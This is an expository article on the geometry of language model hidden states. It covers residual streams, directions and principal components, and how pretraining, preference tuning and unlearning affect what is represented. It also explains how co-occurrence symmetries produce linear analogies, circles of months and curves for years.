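# The geometry of language model representations, and how fine-tuning changes it

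## How a language model represents text as points in a space

A language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. To get these probabilities, it first computes long lists of numbers from the text. Two numbers specify a point on a sheet of paper, and three specify a point in a room. In the same way, a list of 4,096 numbers specifies a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Nobody can picture such a space, but lengths, angles and distances are defined in it as usual. The geometry of a model's representations is the arrangement of these points, that is, which texts give nearby points and in which directions the points spread out.

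Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, then train it further to follow instructions, refuse certain requests or lose certain knowledge. If the further training stops the model from producing some piece of information, that information may be missing from the lists of numbers, or it may still be there but no longer reach the output. A user sees the same thing in both cases, so researchers have to examine the numbers to tell them apart.

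### From a sentence to a prediction

Almost every large language model is a transformer, a type of neural network that *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains step by step. Take the unfinished sentence "The opposite of hot is". The model first splits it into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words; here each of the five words is one token. The model then looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each token in a table that covers its whole vocabulary. This vector is the token's embedding. Each embedding has 4,096 numbers in the smaller version of Olmo 3, a model that Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) document from its training data onwards in *Olmo 3*. At this point, the vector for "hot" is the same whatever words surround it.

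The five vectors then pass through a stack of 32 layers. Each layer adds something to each vector rather than replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total at each token position the residual stream. It is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. A hidden state is the value of that total at one position after one layer. The five-word sentence, with five tokens and 32 layers, therefore has 160 hidden states, which contain 655,360 numbers in total.

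Each layer makes two additions to the stream. The first comes from attention, which moves information between positions. To update the vector at "is", an attention head computes a weight for that position and each earlier one, sums their vectors using those weights, and multiplies the sum by a matrix. Many heads do this in parallel, and the layer adds all their results to the stream. The second addition comes from a feed-forward network, which treats each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get several thousand values, passes these through a non-linear function, and adds a fixed vector to the stream for each value, scaled by that value. Because attention draws only on the current and earlier positions, only the last position's vector can reflect the whole input, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out. The model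 predicts the next token from that vector.

The final matrix, the unembedding, holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. A candidate token's score, or logit, is the inner product of its unembedding vector with the last hidden state, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. Scores can be negative and need not sum to 1, so the softmax function turns them into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the sum of these powers over all tokens, so a token with score *s* gets probability *e*ˢ / Σ *e*ˢ′.

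A toy model with two-number vectors, one layer and a vocabulary of three possible answers shows the arithmetic. If the embedding of "is" is (0.5, 0), attention adds (1.5, 1.5) and the feed-forward network adds (1, −0.5), the last hidden state is the sum, (3, 1).

| Candidate | Unembedding vector | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| cold | (1, 1) | 3 + 1 = 4 | 0.879 |
| warm | (1, −1) | 3 − 1 = 2 | 0.119 |
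| Paris | (−1, 1) | −3 + 1 = −2 | 0.002 |

Because the hidden state is a sum, each score splits into one contribution per component, a decomposition that Ferrando and colleagues write out for the full transformer. The score of "cold" is 0.5 from the embedding, 3 from attention and 0.5 from the feed-forward network. For "warm" the same three parts are 0.5, 0 and 1.5. So in the toy it is attention that puts "cold" ahead. (Real models also rescale vectors along the way, an operation called layer normalisation, and the split is exact only if one holds the scale fixed.)

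Elhage and colleagues draw two conclusions from the additive design. First, information that a layer adds to the stream stays there unless a later layer adds something that cancels it. They saw hints that some neurons and heads do this. Second, the individual coordinates of the stream have no special meaning. Rotating the whole space doesn't change the model's behavior if every matrix that interacts with it is rotated to match. There is therefore no reason to expect a concept to correspond to a particular coordinate, such as coordinate 17, so researchers look for directions instead.

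### Directions, angles and spread

A direction is a vector of length 1. The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers, so (0.6, 0.8) has length √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1 and is a direction. The projection of a hidden state onto a direction is their inner product, which measures how far the state lies along that direction. For the toy state (3, 1), it is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. If position along (0.6, 0.8) tracked a concept such as formality, 2.6 would be this text's formality score. Subtracting 2.6 times the direction from the state leaves (1.44, −1.08), whose projection onto the direction is zero. Many methods for removing a concept from a model start from this subtraction.

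Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is the inner product divided by both lengths, which equals the cosine of the angle between the vectors. It is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones, and −1 for opposite ones. The state (3, 1) has length √10, about 3.16, and (0.6, 0.8) has length 1, so their cosine similarity is 2.6 / 3.16 = 0.82, an angle of about 35 degrees.

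Principal components describe how a whole set of points varies. Suppose four texts give the hidden states (5, 5), (1, 1), (4, 2) and (2, 4). Their mean is (3, 3), and subtracting it leaves (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The first principal component is the direction along which these centred points vary most, here the diagonal (0.71, 0.71), with a variance of 4. The second is the direction of greatest variance among those perpendicular to the first, here (0.71, −0.71), with a variance of 1. The first component therefore accounts for 80% of the total variance. The original coordinates don't show this difference individually, because each has a variance of 2.5. In a real model the same calculation yields thousands of components, and measures such as effective rank summarise how many of them contribute substantially to the variance.

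The four points also show how cosine similarity can mislead. The points (5, 5) and (1, 1) are the furthest apart, yet their cosine similarity is 1, the highest possible value. Subtracting the mean, (3, 3), from both points changes it to −1. This shared offset had hidden the difference between them, and real models have such offsets too.

### Near-perpendicular directions in high dimensions

Two random directions in a plane can make any angle, but in thousands of dimensions they are almost always close to perpendicular. If we rotate the space so that the first direction points along the first axis, its cosine with the second is the first coordinate of the second direction's unit vector. The squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1, and all *d* coordinates of a random one have the same distribution, so each squared coordinate averages 1/*d*. The cosine averages zero, because both signs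 are equally likely, so its standard deviation is 1/√*d*. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) calculates this for 384 dimensions, where the typical cosine is about 0.051 and the typical angle is within about 3 degrees of a right angle. In 4,096 dimensions, the typical cosine is 1/64, or about 0.016, and the typical angle is within one degree of a right angle.

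A space of *d* dimensions can hold only *d* exactly perpendicular directions. If the cosine between any two directions can differ from zero by a small tolerance ε, the number that fit grows exponentially with ε²*d*, as *Random vector generation of a semantic space* (2017) notes. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions exceed a tolerance of 0.1 about once in seven billion draws. Fifty thousand random directions, about twelve times the number of dimensions, form about 1.25 billion pairs, so most likely all of them would stay within the tolerance.

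Smaller spaces have room for fewer nearly perpendicular vectors. The best-known theorem here is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, by which one can map a set of points into far fewer dimensions while roughly keeping their distances. Luisto (2025), in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, calculates that the lemma guarantees only about 13 vectors with cosines up to about a third in 768 dimensions, even though that space has 768 exactly perpendicular ones. For a tolerance of 0.1 in the same space, Luisto estimates that between a thousand and a hundred thousand vectors are achievable in practice.

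These figures are for random directions, but the vectors inside a trained model are not random. Luisto measured the cosines between all pairs of token embeddings in several older models with 768 dimensions, where random directions would usually give values within a few hundredths of zero. The average was 0.27 in GPT-2 and 0.44 in one version of BERT, but only 0.02 in the base version of RoBERTa. Much of this can come from an offset that all the vectors share, like the (3, 3) above, so *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) states the near-perpendicular result for vectors whose mean is zero. In 4,096 dimensions, a cosine of 0.3 is about 19 standard deviations above the average for random directions, but two raw embeddings may have that cosine only because of the shared offset.

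### What each stage of training optimises

Training adjusts the numbers in the matrices, called weights, to lower the loss. The loss is a number that measures how badly the model did, and what it measures differs between stages of training.

**Pretraining** uses ordinary text, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. In the toy example, the loss is 0.13 if the text continues with "cold" and 2.13 if it continues with "warm". Ettinger and colleagues pretrained the smaller Olmo 3 on 5.93 trillion tokens, then continued on 100 billion selected tokens and on 50 billion from a mix with many long documents. The result is called a base model, though the label is a little loose here because the selected tokens deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning, the kinds of text that later stages use.

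Fine-tuning is any further training of a pretrained model on narrower data or a new objective. It may change all the weights, or developers may limit it to a low-rank update, which changes each matrix along only a few directions. Post-training is the sequence of fine-tuning stages, commonly three, that turns a base model into an assistant.

**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains the model on example conversations, using the same loss as pretraining. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) lists settings for OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, in which only the assistant's tokens count towards the loss, so the model learns to produce answers and not questions.

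**Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. The loss depends only on how much probability the preferred answer has gained relative to the rejected one since the start of the stage, and it falls as that relative gain grows. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred answers from a strong model and the rejected ones from a much weaker model. They found that training their model to imitate the strong model's answers made it worse, while training it on the pairs improved it.

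**Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR)** trains a model on its own answers instead of on examples to imitate. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and a program checks each one, for instance by comparing it with a known solution or by running code against tests. Training then raises the probability of answers that score above the group's average. If one of four answers is right, it gets a weight of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. If all four are right or all four are wrong, the weights are zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

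**Unlearning** is fine-tuning meant to remove knowledge that the developer lists in a forget set. A simple version raises the pretraining loss on the forget set while keeping it low on other text. Some methods directly alter the hidden states.

The first four objectives, and the simple version of the fifth, depend only on the output probabilities, so the loss alone does not determine what the hidden states contain. Two sets of weights that give the same probabilities on the training data get the same loss, even if a fact can easily be read from one model's hidden states and is absent from the other's.

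### Suppression and erasure

Behavioural suppression is training that stops a model from expressing something, whether or not the model still represents it. Erasure removes information from the hidden states themselves, so that no predictor of a specified kind can recover it. A model computes its output from its hidden states, so information absent from all of them cannot appear in the output, but they may well contain information that the output doesn't show. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) explains that the decoder at the end of the model can become insensitive to a concept while the layers beneath it encode the concept as before.

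If we add a third coordinate to the toy model and set it to zero in all three unembedding vectors, the states (3, 1, 5) and (3, 1, −5) give identical probabilities for "cold", "warm" and "Paris", even though the states are clearly different. Real unembeddings are not this clean, but Elhage and colleagues found that in large models they lie mostly in a small fraction of the available dimensions, so many of the remaining dimensions have little effect on the output.

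A threshold can hide information too. A common non-linear function, ReLU, returns zero for every negative input, so −1 and −3 both become 0. If 4 is first added to each input, the outputs are 3 and 1, and their order is preserved. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) found this effect in small networks trained to suppress one of their outputs. The signal was still present below the threshold, and restoring a single number from an earlier copy of the network brought part of it back. The paper says its results do not establish that unlearning in large language models works the same way.

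The definition of erasure has to specify the kind of predictor, because one kind may fail to recover information that another recovers easily. *LEACE* (2023) gives the standard formal version for linear predictors, which multiply each coordinate by a fixed weight, add up the results and add a constant. A linear probe, the most common tool for finding a property in hidden states, is a linear predictor. The hidden states linearly guard a concept if, for every loss that is convex in the prediction, such as squared error, no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. As *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) explains, this holds exactly when the average hidden state is the same for every value of the concept.

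The four points from before meet that condition if (5, 5) and (1, 1) come from French texts and (4, 2) and (2, 4) from English ones. Both pairs average (3, 3), so the best linear predictor of the language, judged by squared error, makes the same prediction for every hidden state. A nonlinear predictor can still identify the language of all four texts by squaring the difference between the two coordinates, which gives 0 for French and 4 for English. Even a straight line can classify three of the four points correctly, which is possible despite the equal averages because the number of mistakes is not a convex loss. Full erasure would require the hidden states to be statistically independent of the concept, which is a much stronger condition than equal averages.

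There is evidence from more than one kind of training that models can suppress information without erasing it. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) reports that most of the unlearning methods it examined left the target information recoverable from intermediate layers, even where tests of the output indicated success. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, conclude that training a model to refuse certain questions suppresses direct expression of the answers without completely eliminating them. A successful probe shows only that someone can read the information out of a model. Showing that the model itself still uses the information takes an experiment that changes the hidden states and observes the output. A claim that training has removed the information holds only if none of the kinds of predictor it covers can recover that information.

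## How predicting text produces directions, circles and lines

The same shapes appear in the hidden states of many language models, although the pretraining loss alone does not determine how those states are arranged. The difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" is roughly parallel to the difference between those for "man" and "woman", the twelve months lie on a circle, and the years of history lie along a curve. Researchers can derive all three shapes from the statistics of text, but the full derivations are for word embeddings, which are far simpler than transformers. The results for next-token prediction are partial and rest on stronger assumptions.

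### Word embeddings and co-occurrence

A word embedding model gives each word one fixed vector, like a transformer's embedding table without the layers above it. The best-known training method, word2vec, raises the inner product between the vectors of words that appear near each other in a text and lowers it for words paired at random. It learns only from how often each pair of words occurs close together.

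Let P(i, j) be the probability that a pair of nearby words, drawn at random from the text, consists of words i and j, and let P(i) be the frequency of word i. If someone shuffled the text at random, P(i, j) would equal P(i)P(j). The matrix M* has one row and one column for each word, and its entries measure the departure from that baseline:

M*(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] / ½[P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)]

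The entry of M* for two words is 0 if they co-occur as often as expected by chance, 1 if they co-occur three times as often, and −1 if they co-occur a third as often. An older measure, pointwise mutual information (PMI), is the logarithm of the ratio P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j)). In the same three cases it equals 0, 1.10 and −1.10. The two measures diverge at extreme ratios. For words that never occur together, PMI is minus infinity, while the entry of M* is −2.

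If embeddings had unlimited dimensions, the inner products that minimise the word2vec loss would be the PMI values. In practice there are far fewer dimensions than words, so training can only approximate those values. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) derives the approximation that training finds. The paper replaces the loss with a polynomial that approximates it near zero, weights the word pairs so that very frequent ones do not dominate, and uses a single vector per word. The loss then becomes a constant plus a multiple of the squared difference between M* and the matrix of inner products of the embeddings.

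An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The best *d*-dimensional embeddings consist of the *d* leading eigenvectors of M*, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, provided that none of these eigenvalues is negative. Any rotation of these embeddings is equally good. On two billion words of Wikipedia, the simplified model closely matched word2vec in what it learned and the order in which it learned it.

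For example, suppose the vocabulary is winter, spring, summer and autumn, in that order, and M* is 1 for a season with itself, 0 for neighbouring seasons and −1 for opposite ones. Multiplying the matrix by (1, 0, −1, 0) gives (2, 0, −2, 0), so (1, 0, −1, 0) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 2. The vector (0, 1, 0, −1) is also an eigenvector with eigenvalue 2. Dividing each eigenvector by √2 gives it length 1, and multiplying by the square root of its eigenvalue, also √2, restores the original numbers. Winter therefore gets the vector (1, 0), spring (0, 1), summer (−1, 0) and autumn (0, −1). The inner products of these vectors reproduce every entry of the matrix, and the four words are equally spaced around a circle.

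The model learns the eigenvectors one after another because the spread of the embeddings along each one follows an S-shaped curve, which rises sooner for larger eigenvalues. If the spread starts at a small value *s*², it takes about (1/λ) ln(λ/*s*²) units of time to reach the eigenvalue λ. With *s*² = 0.0001, this takes 5.0 units for an eigenvalue of 2 and 9.2 for an eigenvalue of 1. The model therefore learns the strongest patterns in the text first, which on Wikipedia are broad topics.

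### Parallel differences

The king and queen pattern follows from the same factorisation if each word has a list of yes-or-no attributes. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each attribute multiplies the co-occurrence ratio of two words by its own factor, regardless of the other attributes.

In an example with two attributes, royal and female, a shared value multiplies the ratio by 1.5 and a differing value multiplies it by 0.5. "King" and "queen" share one attribute value and differ in the other, so they co-occur 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 times as often as they would by chance. "King" and "woman" differ in both, so their ratio is 0.25. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each attribute contributes ln 1.5 = 0.405 to the PMI if the two words agree on it and ln 0.5 = −0.693 if they differ. These two values are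 −0.144 plus 0.549 and −0.144 minus 0.549. Apart from a constant added to every entry, the PMI matrix then has exactly one eigenvector per attribute, and each word's coordinate along it is ±√0.549 = ±0.74.

| Word | Royal | Female |
|---|---|---|
| king | 0.74 | −0.74 |
| queen | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| man | −0.74 | −0.74 |
| woman | −0.74 | 0.74 |

Queen minus king is (0, 1.48), and so is woman minus man. The famous sum king − man + woman = queen holds exactly.

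The logarithm matters because factorising the raw ratios produces further eigenvectors that encode products of attributes, and the parallelogram bends as the embedding gains dimensions. Korchinski and colleagues checked this on Wikipedia with a standard test of 19,544 analogies. Embeddings built from the logarithm did better than those built from the ratio, and their accuracy levelled off at high dimension. In the model, the analogies also persist despite random noise in the counts and the removal of most of the vocabulary. The model's weak point is its assumption that attributes are independent, which is only roughly true of real words.

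### The circle of months

Some attributes, such as the time of year, have more than two values. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives the geometry of the time of year from a single assumption, called translation symmetry. The assumption is that how often two months co-occur, relative to chance, depends only on the time between them. For example, January and February should co-occur as often, relative to chance, as November and December. Month counts in 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia follow this pattern closely, except for the entries that pair a month with itself. That exception is harmless, because adding the same number to every diagonal entry shifts all the eigenvalues equally and does not change the eigenvectors.

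Write C(r) for the entry of M* for two months that are r months apart. Now give month m the number cos(30°m) and multiply the resulting list of twelve numbers by the matrix. The new entry for month m is a weighted sum of the cosines of all the months. The month r steps later and the month r steps earlier have the same weight, C(r), and their cosines add up neatly:

cos(30°(m + r)) + cos(30°(m − r)) = 2 cos(30°r) cos(30°m)

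Every term in the sum is therefore cos(30°m) times a number that does not depend on m. Multiplying the list of cosines by the matrix scales every entry by the same factor, so the list is an eigenvector. The list of sines is another eigenvector with the same eigenvalue, and the same argument works for 60°m, 90°m and so on.

Because the cosine and sine have equal eigenvalues, the embedding stretches them equally. On the first pair of components, month m has coordinates proportional to (cos 30°m, sin 30°m), so the months lie on a circle, 30 degrees apart. On the second pair, consecutive months are 60 degrees apart and the year goes round the circle twice, so January and July coincide.

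The size of each circle depends on how fast C(r) falls with the gap. In the Wikipedia counts the fall is close to exponential, exp(−gap/σ), summed over all the ways of counting round the year (April is three months after one January and nine months before the next). The derivation puts the year on a scale of length 2, so σ = 1 stands for a decay time of half a year. With many equally spaced points, the amplitude of the *n*th pair is

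aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²))

For σ = 1 and n = 1, this is √(2 / 10.87) = 0.429. A longer formula covers the case of exactly twelve points.

| Pair | Angle per month | Amplitude, many points | Amplitude, twelve points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30° | 0.429 | 0.434 |
| 2 | 60° | 0.222 | 0.233 |
| 3 | 90° | 0.149 | 0.166 |
| 4 | 120° | 0.112 | 0.136 |
| 5 | 150° | 0.090 | 0.122 |

Variance is proportional to the square of the amplitude. For the twelve months, the first pair of principal components accounts for about 61% of the variance and the second pair for about 17%, so a plot of the first pair shows a circle. Adding a third component to the plot bends the circle into a saddle shape, which researchers have named after the Pringles crisp.

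The embeddings from Wikipedia have the predicted frequencies and relative amplitudes, but usually not the predicted overall scale. Karkada and colleagues trace the mismatch to their assumption that M* has no negative eigenvalues, when about half of the real matrix's eigenvalues are negative. They also had to leave out "May" when computing the principal components, because the verb "may" pulls the month's vector off the circle.

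### Years and places

The years of history have a beginning and an end, so their curve does not close. The eigenvectors are still sines and cosines, but their frequencies are no longer whole multiples of one another. If position x runs from −1 for the earliest year to 1 for the latest and σ is again 1, the first component is proportional to sin(2.03x), which rises through most of the period. The second component is proportional to cos(3.29x) minus its average, and is high in the middle and low at both ends. Plotted against each other, the two components trace an open arch. The embeddings of the years 1700 to 2020 follow the predicted curves, except for kinks at the two world wars, where the symmetry breaks down because Wikipedia has so many articles about those years.

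This also explains why a linear probe can read a year or a latitude from a model's vectors even though the points lie on a curve. Position along a line is a sum of sines of increasing frequency (its Fourier series), and the embedding's coordinates are such sines, so a probe only has to add them with the right weights. For points on a long closed sequence, the proof implies that the best probe leaves 39% of the variance in position unexplained if it uses only the lowest frequency, 17% with three frequencies and 6% with ten. In the test on real embeddings, probes were fitted to 60 randomly chosen years between 1900 and 2020, and the training error fell at about the predicted rate. A probe can therefore predict the year well from a representation that winds through many dimensions, so its success does not show that the model keeps a separate axis for time.

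For places, the symmetry is two-dimensional, and real places are not evenly spaced, so the eigenvectors have to be computed numerically. In a model matrix for the 48 contiguous US states, co-occurrence decays with the distance between the states' centres. The leading eigenvectors of this matrix vary slowly across the map. The leading components of word embeddings for the state names show similar slow patterns, although the full set of similarities between states also reflects things other than distance.

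None of the proofs covers a transformer, so the paper also compares its predictions with hidden states from Gemma 2 2B, a language model with 26 layers and 2,304 dimensions. The states were taken at the last token of short prompts such as "The month of the year is January". The months fell on a circle in the right order, and the years fell along an open curve. The slow geographic patterns also appeared once the first component was excluded, which mostly separated two-token names, such as "New York", from the rest. Gemma reads a year digit by digit, so years with the same last two digits, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935, got similar vectors.

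The agreement is good evidence that co-occurrence statistics shape large models as well as small ones. It is not a causal test, because the study did not alter Gemma's training text to see whether the circle changed. The study did run that kind of experiment on word embeddings.

### Why the circle survives deletion

To imitate removing every sentence that mentions two months together, Karkada and colleagues set all the month-with-month entries of M* to zero, the value for unrelated words. This removed the direct evidence for the calendar's order. They then factorised the full matrix for 25,000 words into 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the correct order, and the inner products of their vectors came very close to the original values of the deleted entries.

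The order survives because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs near "December" more often than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Suppose each seasonal word becomes more frequent around a particular time of year. Averaged over the year, the co-occurrence of any two such words then depends only on the time between their peaks, so the translation symmetry extends from twelve words to a large part of the vocabulary. The eigenvalues of the seasonal pattern grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words. Deleting the co-occurrences between months changes only 144 of the matrix's 625 million entries, far too few to disturb an eigenvector with a large eigenvalue.

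The number of dimensions also matters. An embedding with as many dimensions as words could fit the deleted entries as zeros. One with 1,000 dimensions has room only for the patterns that many words share, and these patterns fill in the missing block.

Two further tests support this account. Factorising a tiny matrix for the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, again with the entries for pairs of months set to zero, was enough to recover the order of the months. The order was not recovered when the number words "one" to "seventeen" replaced the seasonal words. Chiang and colleagues had earlier found that analogies also still hold after the sentences containing the relevant word pairs are removed. So, at least in word embeddings, a relation may remain in the geometry even after the texts that state it directly are removed.

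### Other symmetries

Shifts of the calendar by whole months form a group, which is a set of transformations that one can combine and undo. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the argument to other groups. If M* stays the same when a transformation acts on both words of every pair, the embedding's coordinates come from the group's irreducible representations. These are, roughly, the smallest sets of coordinates that the transformations mix only among themselves. For shifts of a twelve-month calendar, they are the cosine and sine pairs described earlier. On a separate Wikipedia sample of 17 million words, Storan and colleagues measured a median step of 31 degrees per month on the first pair of components and 66 degrees on the second. The theory gives 30 and 60.

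Musical chords have a richer symmetry group, because they can be mirrored as well as transposed up or down. Mirroring a chord's notes turns major chords into minor ones. The paper counts which of the 24 major and minor triads occur close together in 371 chorales by Bach. To measure the symmetry, it averages all entries of M* that would be equal if the symmetry were perfect. The averaged matrix has 19 distinct values, compared with 300 in the original, yet it accounts for 82% of the variation. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords came near that figure.

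In their leading plane, the chord embeddings form the circle of fifths, a diagram in music theory that places chords next to each other if they lie seven semitones apart. As with months, the arithmetic explains the order. This plane belongs to the fifth frequency, which advances by 5 × 30 = 150 degrees per semitone. Seven semitones make 1,050 degrees, or three full turns less 30 degrees, so chords a fifth apart are neighbours. The average cosine between the predicted and actual chord vectors was 0.98. It was 0.91 in ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences, but that prediction used component strengths taken from the model's own activations rather than from its training data.

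The third case builds on Berdnikov and Liokumovich's finding that large language models place 188 stars and constellations on a sphere that corresponds to the sky. If co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two objects, the theory predicts that the coordinates should come in blocks of three, five, seven and so on, called spherical harmonics, of which only the first block is the sphere itself. In the hidden states of Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, the first four components belonged mainly to the first block and the next four mainly to the second. The extra component in the first group separated stars from constellations. Five of the seven models examined showed this ordering.

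The link to text is weaker for stars than for months. Researchers looked for the same pattern in 24 astronomy books and kept the four in which co-occurrence correlated with position in the sky. In those four, the average cosine with the true positions was 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled labels and 0.92 for Mistral. Selecting the books by a criterion so close to the result being measured makes a positive result more likely. Their simulations suggest that 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind would close the gap with Mistral. A model of that size could well have been trained on that much, but nobody has counted the mentions of stars in Mistral's training data.

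The theory applies only to families of words whose statistics have some symmetry. Months, chords and stars are favourable cases, but for most words no one has identified a symmetry group.

### From word pairs to next tokens

Unlike word2vec, next-token prediction pairs a token's unembedding vector with the vector of a whole context, the last hidden state. The natural counterpart of M* is a table with a row per token and a column per context. In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) study a version in which each entry is 1 if the token ever follows the context in the training data and 0 if not, minus the average of its column. They find that the trained vectors line up with the leading components of this table, much as word embeddings line up with the eigenvectors of M*. In a small transformer trained on sentences about animals and plants, the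 broad distinction between animals and plants emerged by epoch 20, and finer distinctions, such as whether something lives in water, emerged between epochs 40 and 200.

The assumptions are stronger than before. Each context's vector must be able to change independently of the others, training must run to its limit, and there must be at least as many dimensions as tokens. Gemma 2 2B doesn't meet the last condition, since it has 2,304 dimensions for about 256,000 tokens. The proof that strong components come first also uses squared error instead of the usual loss.

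In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) ask why the vector difference between two tokens that differ in one concept should always point the same way. In their model, the concepts behind a text are hidden yes-or-no variables. Each combination of values produces a different token, so the token determines the value of every concept. A context fixes some concepts and leaves the others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but leaves gender open, so the probabilities of "king" and "queen" are the probabilities of the two genders given royalty.

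#### Matching log-odds

Their first result on parallel differences uses the fact that, under a softmax, the log-odds of two tokens (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities) equal the difference between their scores. If f is the context vector and g(king) and g(queen) are unembedding vectors, the log-odds of "king" against "queen" equal the inner product of f with g(king) − g(queen).

The theorem assumes that these log-odds have the same value in every context that leaves gender open, and for every pair of tokens that differ only in gender. This value must be the overall log-odds of the concept. If male is the right value 60% of the time, the log-odds are ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405. Suppose two contexts that leave gender open have the two-dimensional vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1). The difference g(king) − g(queen) must have an inner product of 0.405 with both, and the only vector that does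 is (0.405, 0). The difference g(man) − g(woman) must satisfy the same two equations, so it is the same vector.

The conclusion holds only within the space that such contexts span. If the vectors had a third coordinate that was zero in all these contexts, the equations would not determine it, and the two differences might not match in that coordinate. The condition on the log-odds is also strict. It holds if all the concepts are statistically independent, but in ordinary text the odds of male against female depend on the rest of what the context establishes.

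#### Gradient descent

The second result drops the condition on the log-odds and relies instead on how training proceeds. It applies to contexts that determine the concept's value. For example, after a context that fixes the gender as female, the probability of "king" should be zero. No finite scores produce a probability of exactly zero, so gradient descent keeps pushing the scores apart. The difference vectors therefore grow without limit, and only the direction in which they grow matters in the end.

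Jiang and colleagues prove that this direction is the same for every pair of tokens that differ in the concept. They assume there are only two contexts, one that fixes the concept as present and one that fixes it as absent, and that neither fixes anything else. The two contexts have different vectors, and training changes only the unembeddings, with a suitable step size. Each pair of tokens adds exp(−Δ·f₁) + exp(Δ·f₀) to a simplified loss, where Δ is the unembedding of the token with the concept minus that of the token without it, and f₁ and f₀ are the vectors of the contexts with the concept present and absent.

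Let f₁ be (1, 1) and f₀ be (−1, 1). Suppose the difference between one pair of tokens starts at (0, 1) and the difference between another pair starts at (0, −1), so the two point in opposite directions. The loss falls as the first coordinate grows, and for any fixed first coordinate it is lowest when the second is zero. If training takes small steps, then by the time the first coordinate reaches 3, the second is 0.06 for one pair and −0.06 for the other. The angle between the two differences has fallen from 180 degrees to about 2, and it keeps shrinking. The calculation does not depend on how common the concept is in the text.

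In a real model, the context vectors also change during training. A third theorem allows for this but adds the assumption that the token differences and the two context vectors all start out perpendicular to one another and equally long, which is nearly true of random vectors in thousands of dimensions. The token differences still all become parallel, and they also align with f₁ − f₀, the difference between the two context vectors. If this also happens in real models, reading a concept from a context and raising the scores of the matching tokens involve the same direction.

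Simulations suggest that concepts can become directions under weaker conditions than the theorems assume. Vectors were trained with the ordinary loss on data from random networks of three to seven concepts with random dependencies. Vector differences for the same concept had average cosines between 0.97 and 1.00, although the set-up did not force the log-odds to match. In the language model LLaMA-2, the average difference between French and Spanish versions of the same text aligned better with matching token differences than with unrelated ones, but the cosines were lower than in the simulations. The paper points to the complexity of natural language, and adds that an abstract concept may not occupy a single dimension. This second point is also one of the objections to the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models represent concepts as directions.

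The later paper *I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) removes the requirement that each token reveal all the concepts behind it and allows concepts with more than two values. It states that the last hidden state is approximately a linear function of the log-probabilities of each combination of concept values, given the context. With a single yes-or-no concept, this reduces to one direction, and the position along it is proportional to the log-odds. A context that makes the concept 50% likely sits at 0, one that makes it 90% likely at 2.2 units, and one that makes it 99% likely at 4.6.

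This result also depends on strong conditions. The model must have learned the true next-token probabilities, and the context and the next token together must nearly determine the concepts. There must also be a set of reference tokens, one more than the number of dimensions, for which knowing which token occurred barely changes the probabilities of the concepts. Liu and colleagues consider this last condition reasonable because a token depends on only a few of the many concepts. It is less plausible for tokens like "king" and "queen", which differ in one concept and fully determine it.

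### Contexts and layers

None of these theories explains how the model computes a vector from text. In the word embedding results, each word has a single vector regardless of the sentence it appears in. Jiang and colleagues let the model look up a separate vector for each combination of known and unknown concepts, and Zhao and Thrampoulidis list the role of the transformer's architecture as an open problem. Liu and colleagues describe only the final representation, which feeds the softmax. These theorems don't determine what the hidden states look like in the middle layers.

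When Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma only the names of the months, "May" stayed off the circle in every layer, as it does in word embeddings. When they put "The month of the year is" in front, the distortion faded over successive layers. Attention had evidently brought in the information that "May" was the month and not the verb. Pair counts can account for the circle and the original distortion but not for the correction, and Karkada and colleagues say they have no theory of it.

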